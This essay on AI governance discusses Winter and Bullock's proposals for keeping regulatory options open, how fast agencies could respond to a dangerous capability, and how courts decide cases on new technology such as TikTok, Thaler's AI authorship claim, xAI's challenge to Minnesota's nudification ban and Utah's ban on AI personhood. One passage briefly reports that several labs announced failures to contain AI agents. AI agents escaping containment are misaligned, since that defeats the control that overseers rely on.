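To use a choice that it has kept open, a government needs information about the danger, the authority to respond and enough speed. Each of Winter and Bullock's main measures supplies one of these:

| Measure | What it mainly supplies | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| **Reporting duties** | Information | Companies have to tell the government what their safety tests found. |
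| **Whistleblower protection** | Information | Employees can safely report a danger that their managers would rather hide. |
| **Testing capacity** | Information | Officials can check a company's claims for themselves. |
| **Updatable definitions** | Speed | An agency can apply a law to new kinds of system without waiting for the legislature. |
| **Expert staff** | Speed | The government doesn't have to start hiring in the middle of a crisis. |
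| **Security of model weights** | Authority | A government keeps control over a system that thieves or foreign spies might otherwise copy. |

Reporting duties can be very light. Winter and Bullock estimate that one proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. AI companies did not object to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

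Events this summer strengthened the case for such a duty. LawAI (2026), the institute where Winter and Bullock work, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute announced serious failures to contain AI agents in the weeks before 24 August. A government that relies on voluntary announcements can't know how many other failures there were. The British institute's failure also suggests that testing dangerous systems creates some danger, which a government has to weigh against what it learns from the tests.

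Whistleblower protection is useful because a company can endanger people without breaking any law. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a similar model without warning. California's law on advanced AI protects people who report catastrophic risks, but only if managing those risks is part of their job. A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect people who report "substantial and specific" dangers.

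A vetoed California bill, SB 1047, shows why definitions need updating. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had one of the best reasoning models, built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Legislators would have needed a new bill to lower the threshold, whereas an agency could have changed it much faster. But Winter and Bullock concede that the threshold was probably there to reassure small companies that the law would not apply to them. An agency could also narrow a definition quickly, so a government that disliked a ban could use that power to weaken it.

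Governments may find staff the hardest thing to obtain, because AI companies pay far more. Bullock (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times as much funding as its American counterpart. One of the essay's cheaper suggestions is a reserve of private-sector experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency.

Winter and Bullock also want Congress to leave state AI laws in place until it decides what should replace them. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Only 27 bills became federal law in 2023, so if the proposal had passed, Congress might have taken a very long time to reverse it or pass replacement laws.

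The package does much more to inform governments than to give them authority to act. A government could adopt every measure in the table and still have no legal power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous system. Winter and Bullock leave out broader emergency powers because governments might abuse them. But they suggest that regulators could adopt "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated event occurs. These rules may be the most important part of the proposal for a danger that spreads quickly, but Winter and Bullock say little about them.

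### Convenient for companies, dangerous in government hands

Radical optionality could suit AI companies because it postpones binding rules. Bullock discussed this concern on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*. In his own article, he tells people who want stricter rules that his approach would still be better for them than the status quo. He adds that its measures are more politically realistic than a treaty against advanced AI or a moratorium on data centres.

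This is a good answer if legislators pass these measures as well as stricter ones, or if stricter ones have no chance of passing. It fails if they pass a reporting law instead of a binding rule and tell voters that they have dealt with AI. A sensible company might support reporting and testing because it prefers a competent regulator to a panicking one, so companies' support for these measures isn't evidence of a trick.

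A bigger problem with the timing is that Winter and Bullock would have governments regulate once the need is clear, and a company can always say it isn't clear yet. A commenter on Bullock's article called this the harder problem. If the strategy's supporters said in advance what evidence would make them vote for binding rules, it would be much harder to accuse them of stalling.

Other critics fear the government more than the companies, because officials who are given new powers may start to use them where they aren't needed. Winter and Bullock reply that reporting duties and testing powers are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They also want the law to forbid officials from using AI systems that would carry out illegal orders.

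In Import AI, Clark agrees with all their recommendations but doubts that the powers are so harmless. He thinks a motivated government can make a modest power far more forceful than its drafters imagined. Clark has a stake because his company would have to obey the rules, but Winter and Bullock's own example supports him. They write that the US government appears to have used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute.

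Their reply works well for reporting duties, where the likely abuses are leaked trade secrets and pointless paperwork. It is less convincing for updatable definitions, because an official could redraw a category to catch a company that had criticised the president. Another reader of Bullock's article argued that a Supreme Court decision in June, which let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, makes it harder to build an expert staff there. An expiry date like the one in the model clause would limit the danger of such redrawing, but it would not protect a company until then.

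### When a response comes too late

AI might also improve so fast that no agency could keep up. One reader of Import AI doubted that governments, working at the normal speed of policymaking, could set up auditors and testing offices before automation overtook them. Winter and Bullock would answer that governments must start preparing now because they are slow. But starting early helps only if governments can then act fast enough.

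Suppose that in month 0 an AI system becomes able to attack power grids without human help. By month 9, so many people have a copy or an imitation that no government can control it. The government has to detect the capability, make a rule and enforce it before then. The table gives invented but plausible times, in months:

| | Unprepared government that needs a new statute | Prepared agency that can write rules | Prepared agency with an if-then rule |
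|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| **Rulemaking** | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| **Enforcement** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | 27 | 10 | 4 |

With an if-then rule, officials have done the writing in advance. They only need a month to confirm that the stated event has occurred.

Preparation cuts the response from 27 months to 10, but thieves need only 9 months to spread the system. The agency could finish in month 7 by not asking for public comments, though Winter and Bullock acknowledge that such shortcuts deprive the public of a say. Better tests might help more. If the agency could tell from weaker systems that the capability was three months away, it would start in month −3 instead of month 2 and finish in month 5. Better security could also make the 10-month response fast enough, for example if thieves needed 12 months to spread the system.

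These margins are thin, and real agencies are often slower. The FAA took about 13 months just to publish its proposal on supersonic flight after Trump ordered it to act. A response that should take 7 months can easily take 10 if a company sues or a minister hesitates.

A revisable approach that relies on reacting to danger works only if

detection + rulemaking + enforcement < time until the capability spreads.

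Even the if-then rule is too slow if the capability spreads in three months, and no reaction can be fast enough if a company publishes the weights on the first day. A government also cannot react to a danger that gives no warning. In all these cases, a binding rule has to be in force before the capability appears. It might ban such systems altogether, or forbid companies to release an advanced system until an independent examiner has tested it. If the system could do its damage before release, the rule would have to cover development.

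A rule that takes effect early holds back safe systems as well as dangerous ones. Suppose that testing every advanced system before release costs society $2 billion a year in delays, and that the spread of a dangerous one would cost $1 trillion. If testing would reliably prevent that spread, it is worthwhile when the chance of such a system appearing is above 0.2 percent a year. For software that recommends films, the possible harm is far too small to justify the delay, so the government can wait for complaints.

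The need for speed is a reason to pass a rule early, but not to make it permanent. A ban that legislators must review every three years takes effect as soon as a permanent one would. If they lifted it, however, the government would again have to rely on reacting in time. Before lifting such a ban, legislators should ask both whether the systems they know about are safe and how quickly the government could detect and stop a dangerous one.

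## How courts decide while the facts are unsettled

A regulator can look for a danger before anyone gets hurt, but a court normally has to wait until someone sues. The judges must then decide the case, even if the technology is new and the evidence is thin. They have several ways to do this without settling much beyond the case itself.

### One case at a time

Judges build the common law, the rules that come from past decisions rather than statutes, largely in small steps. Suppose an AI system gives a farmer bad advice about pesticides and she sues the company that built it. The judge could rule that AI companies are always liable for bad advice, or only that this company is liable because it ignored earlier complaints about the same mistake. The second ruling is the smaller step, and another judge could still treat a medical system differently.

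Sunstein defends narrow rulings in *One Case at a Time* (1999). He argues that judges who know little about a subject do less damage if they decide only what they must, and that this leaves elected politicians more room to decide the rest. He thinks narrow rulings work well when the facts are changing quickly, but concedes that broader rulings are better when people need to plan ahead.

The legal scholar Alexander Bickel pointed out in *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962) that the Supreme Court can strike down a law, uphold it or decline to decide, and that upholding a bad law lends it the Court's prestige. He therefore admired the ways judges avoid a question, such as ruling that the wrong person has sued or that the dispute has come too early.

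Avoiding a question can seriously harm the people waiting for an answer. In the mid-1950s the Supreme Court avoided ruling on Virginia's ban on interracial marriage, a decision Bickel thought prudent. The Court did not strike down the ban until 1967, and its ruling could not restore the years of marriage that couples had lost in the meantime.

Narrow rulings have a similar drawback, according to the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. In *Abandoning the Guidance Function* (2007), he criticizes a Supreme Court decision about a pupil who had unfurled a banner reading "Bong Hits 4 Jesus". The Court let the school punish him but said little that would help a head teacher faced with a different banner. Schauer argues that the Court hears very few cases, so thousands of people have to work out from each one what they may do. An AI company deciding whether to build a product has the same difficulty.

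Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A wrong broad ruling does little harm if it is easy to reverse.

### How hard each kind of ruling is to undo

| Ruling | Example | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| **Interim order** | A judge suspends a state AI law until the trial. | The same judge or an appeals court; otherwise it ends with the case |
| **Common-law rule** | Judges hold AI developers liable for bad advice. | A later court, or the legislature by ordinary statute |
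| **Reading of a statute** | Judges decide that "author" means a human. | The legislature, by amending the statute, or a later court |
| **Constitutional ruling against a law** | Judges hold that a ban on an AI system violates free speech. | A later court, or a constitutional amendment |

Legislators can reverse the effect of a ruling that upholds a law much more easily than that of a ruling that strikes one down. Congress could repeal a ban on superintelligence that the Supreme Court had upheld, but it could not simply pass the ban again if the Court had struck it down.

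A court's interpretation of a statute can also last longer than its place in the table suggests. In 1964 the Supreme Court ruled that a patent holder could not collect royalties after the patent expired. Many economists thought the ruling was mistaken, but the Court kept it in *Kimble v. Marvel* (2015), partly because Congress could change the law, though Congress had not done so in half a century. A rule that either judges or legislators could change may stay in place because judges leave the change to legislators, who are busy with other things.

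### TikTok and the warning about the future

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would in effect ban TikTok unless its Chinese parent company sold it. TikTok argued that the law violated the free speech rights of the company and its 170 million American users. The Supreme Court heard the case on 10 January 2025 and ruled a week later, two days before the ban was due to start.

The Court upheld the law without dissent in *TikTok v. Garland*, but on narrow grounds. It assumed without deciding that the law was subject to First Amendment scrutiny. It found that the government's concern about China collecting Americans' data was enough to justify the law, so it did not have to rely on the more contentious argument that China might manipulate what users saw. It added that a law aimed at any other company would need a separate analysis.

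The justices said they should be cautious about new technologies with transformative capabilities, especially because they had had so little time to decide the case. They quoted Justice Felix Frankfurter, who wrote in a 1944 case about taxing airliners that judges should take care not to "embarrass the future".

Frankfurter's caution worked fairly well. The 1944 decision let Minnesota, an airline's home state, tax its whole fleet, but did not rule out a different arrangement if other states could show that they also had a claim to tax it. Ten years later the Court let Nebraska tax a share of another airline's planes. Aviation had grown greatly by then, and a sweeping rule from 1944 might have prevented states from dividing the tax sensibly. But between the two decisions, airlines could not be sure how many states might tax the same plane.

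*TikTok v. Garland* also gives drafters little help in predicting whether a ban on superintelligence would survive a free-speech challenge. A company could argue that the ban restricts speech because it would forbid people to write certain software or publish certain model weights. But the justices relied on TikTok's ties to a foreign adversary, which an American AI company doesn't have.

The Court decided only that Congress was allowed to pass the law, so the ruling didn't determine what happened to TikTok, either. President Trump repeatedly told officials not to enforce the law, until a new joint venture took over the American business in January 2026.

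### Thaler and the human author

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system that made a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. In 2018 he applied to register the copyright and named the machine as the only author. The US Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

The judges based their decision on the wording of the Copyright Act. For example, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and passes to the author's surviving family, and an owner who transfers it has to sign a document. These rules make little sense for a machine, so the judges concluded that Congress meant a human being had to create the work in the first place. A company can still count as the author of what its employees write.

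Liebman cites the case when discussing whether any court has recognized AI as a legal person, but the judges decided only the narrower question of whether a human had to create the work. A company is a legal person and still needs a human to create the work, so an AI system with full legal personhood would also have lost this case.

The Copyright Office had also argued that the Constitution itself requires a human author. If the judges had agreed, Congress could not have amended the Copyright Act to cover works made by AI. They declined to consider the argument, so this case leaves Congress free to make that change. The judges mentioned Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and suggested that Congress and the Copyright Office could deal with such creative machines when they exist.

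They also left open how much a person has to contribute when using AI as a tool, a question that matters far more to working artists. Thaler argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the judges held that he had raised this too late. Jason Allen, who says he wrote at least 624 prompts to make a prize-winning image, has sued the Copyright Office in Colorado over that question.

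The full appeals court declined to rehear Thaler's case, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to take it. That doesn't mean the justices agreed with the ruling, since they turn down nearly all cases. In the more than seven years since Thaler's application, AI image generators had gone from a curiosity to an everyday tool.

### Harm that a final judgment cannot repair

Since a lawsuit can take years, somebody has to decide what happens in the meantime. A preliminary injunction is an order that forbids something, such as enforcing a new law, until the judge has decided the case. In federal court, a person who wants one generally has to show that

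1. they are likely to win in the end,
2. they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order,
3. this harm outweighs the harm that the order would do to the other side, and
4. the order would serve the public interest.

Irreparable harm is harm that winning the case later would not put right. Suppose a neighbour is about to cut down a 300-year-old oak that may be yours. If the court rules for you after the tree is felled, it cannot restore the tree. A customer's unpaid $5,000 debt to a shop is different, because the shop can collect the money after the judgment.

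In a 1986 case Judge Richard Posner, the father of the Eric Posner who wrote about entrenchment with Vermeule, turned the test into a formula. The judge should grant the injunction if

P × harm from wrongly refusing it > (1 − P) × harm from wrongly granting it,

where P is the probability that the person asking for it will win the case. Both harms include only what the final judgment can't repair. Suppose a company has a 60 percent chance of proving that a state AI law is unconstitutional. It would lose $10 million for good if the law wrongly stayed in force, while other people would suffer $40 million of lasting harm if the judge wrongly suspended it. The left side is $6 million and the right side $16 million, so the judge should leave the law in force even though it is probably invalid. The company would need more than an 80 percent chance of winning.

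This is close to the reasoning behind option value, since the judge expects to know more later and tries to avoid irreversible losses. But the formula needs a probability, and other judges have objected that it makes a rough judgment look precise.

A recent case illustrates the test. It concerns Minnesota's ban on "nudification", the use of AI to turn a real person's picture into a sexual one. According to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*, the state Senate passed the ban unanimously and only one House member did not support it. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages.

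The ban took effect on 1 August 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the image generator Grok Imagine, sued on 27 July and asked for an injunction two days later. It argued that the ban was so broad that it violated free speech. AI Challenge Watch's page on the lawsuit, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, reports that the judge refused an emergency order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September.

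The judge's main reason was that xAI waited nearly three months to sue after the governor signed the ban in May, which a company facing serious and immediate harm would probably not have done. The judge also found no irreparable harm, and thought the balance of harms and the public interest favoured the state "steeply". The judge seems right about the balance. A woman can't make her classmates forget a fake nude picture of her that they have passed around, whereas xAI can switch the feature back on if it wins, although it may never recover the lost income, because it is usually hard to get damages from a state.

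According to AI Challenge Watch, the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. In Posner's formula, this makes sense if wrongly refusing the injunction would do no lasting harm, since the left side is then zero whatever P is. But in free-speech cases, the likelihood of winning is hard to separate from irreparable harm. The Supreme Court said in *Elrod v. Burns* (1976) that losing First Amendment freedoms, even briefly, is an irreparable injury. xAI could therefore argue on appeal that the judge had to consider whether the ban violated free speech before finding that it did no irreparable harm. The state could answer that xAI can't have found the prospect of the ban so serious if it tolerated it until the last week.

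xAI filed a notice of appeal on the day of the ruling, and the appeals court does not appear to have decided by early October. The refusal is therefore provisional in two ways. The appeals court could reverse it, and even if it doesn't, the trial judge could still find the ban unconstitutional.

The same test would make it hard for a company to get a ban on superintelligence suspended. If wrongly suspending the ban could lead to extinction, the right side of the formula would be enormous, and the company would have to show that it was almost certain to win. But people who asked a judge to stop a superintelligence project that was legal would probably fail too. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about whales and naval sonar, the Supreme Court held that irreparable harm must be likely, not just possible. Few judges would call extinction likely on the present evidence.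 So judges would tend to leave the law as legislators had left it, whether or not it included a ban.

### Whether a legislature can take a question away from judges

Utah's law forbids judges to recognize AI systems, animals or rivers as legal persons, so they cannot develop the law on that question case by case. In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project and a local lawyer asked a state court to strike the law down. The group is concerned with animals, but the ruling would apply equally to AI.

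The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* argues that judges have always created and abolished legal rights. Utah's Supreme Court, for example, abolished the right to sue someone for sleeping with one's spouse. The group concludes that legislators took over a power that the state constitution gives to judges.

It also objects to deciding so early. One of its lawyers, quoted by the Nonhuman Rights Project (2025), complains that the law binds judges who will decide cases "in a context none of us can foretell or imagine".

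In its *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss and Memorandum in Support Thereof*, the Utah Attorney General's Office replies that legislators may override the common law whenever they like, which Utah's Supreme Court confirmed in 2019 in a case about access to streams. It adds that a court can strike down the whole law only if no application of it would be valid, and forbidding judges to let two animals marry would surely be valid.

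The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum Opposing Motion Authorized by Rule 12(b)* concedes that legislators can reverse judges' decisions, but denies that they can remove an entire subject from the common law before any judge has considered it. It points out that Utah's constitution limits the legislature's power to abolish existing legal remedies without providing a reasonable substitute.

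That concession seems to give the state the stronger legal argument. If a judge had recognized a chimpanzee as a legal person in 2023, legislators could have reversed the decision in 2024, and it is hard to see why they may not forbid such a decision in advance. But the timing matters to anyone worried about uncertainty, because legislators who wait for a ruling have a real dispute to consider, with evidence from both sides, that they would never see if they had forbidden the ruling first.

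The group's best example of an existing remedy is the pet trust. Utah allows people to leave money in trust for a pet, which the group says already makes the pet a legal person for that one purpose. The group argues that the new law would stop anyone from enforcing such a trust. The state answers that the constitution guarantees access to the courts for people, not animals.

The group also reads the law as an attempt to bind later legislatures. The state says the law is not "set in stone" and that legislators can amend or repeal it in the usual way. That answer would be useful to anyone who later wanted Utah's legislature to grant AI systems some limited status.

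The judge did not decide any of this. A person normally needs standing to sue, which means the law has injured them and a ruling could help. The group claimed no such injury from the Utah law and relied on an exception that Utah's courts had long allowed for issues of great public importance. The state answered that someone in an actual dispute over a pet trust would be a better plaintiff, and that the subject was a political matter unsuitable for judges.

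While the case was pending, Utah's legislature passed S.B. 203, which ended the exception for private lawsuits on 7 May 2025. The group argued that S.B. 203 could not apply to a case already filed or to a constitutional challenge. On 8 May the judge dismissed the case on what Liebman calls "justiciability grounds", meaning that it was not a dispute the court could decide. The Regulatory Review's description of the case as pending was therefore out of date, unless it referred to an appeal.

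Judges elsewhere have told the Nonhuman Rights Project to try the legislature instead. In 2023 a Colorado judge refused to free five elephants from a zoo and wrote that the group's project was "appropriately directed to the legislature", according to the law firm Duane Morris (2023). Utah's legislature has now told judges not to consider the question. Liebman thinks judges should stop deferring to legislatures, because the debates in Idaho and Utah were full of misinformation. That is a good criticism of those debates, but it doesn't show that judges would do better.

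### Who can bring a question back to court

A court can review a mistaken ban only if the ban injures someone who is able to sue. An AI company threatened with prosecution could challenge a ban on superintelligence, but a patient whom a superintelligence might have cured probably could not, because nobody can show that the cure would have existed.

People who fear a catastrophe can also struggle to show that they have standing to sue. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt American participation in the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they thought it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. An appeals court ruled in 2010 that a speculative fear of future harm did not give them standing. Judges are therefore much more likely to hear arguments that a ban costs a company money than arguments that it is too weak or that patients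 die because of it.

A law that denies AI legal personhood is even harder to challenge, because the most obvious plaintiff, the AI system itself, can't sue. A human could still raise the question in an ordinary dispute, such as a supplier's suit to collect a debt from an AI agent that no company owns. A judge in Utah could then consider whether the law was constitutional, but could not refuse to apply it just because the result was unfair.

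Legislators can make it easier to sue as well as harder. S.B. 203 still allows a lawsuit without the usual injury if another statute authorizes it, so Utah could let a named body, such as a scientific committee, sue if officials ignored a duty to review the ban on AI personhood. Congress has less freedom, because the US Constitution requires anyone who sues in federal court to have a real injury of their own. It could more safely give the right to sue to companies whose products a ban covers, because they do have such an injury. Those companies would have a strong incentive to make sure a review took place, but judges would again hear mainly from people who wanted the ban lifted.
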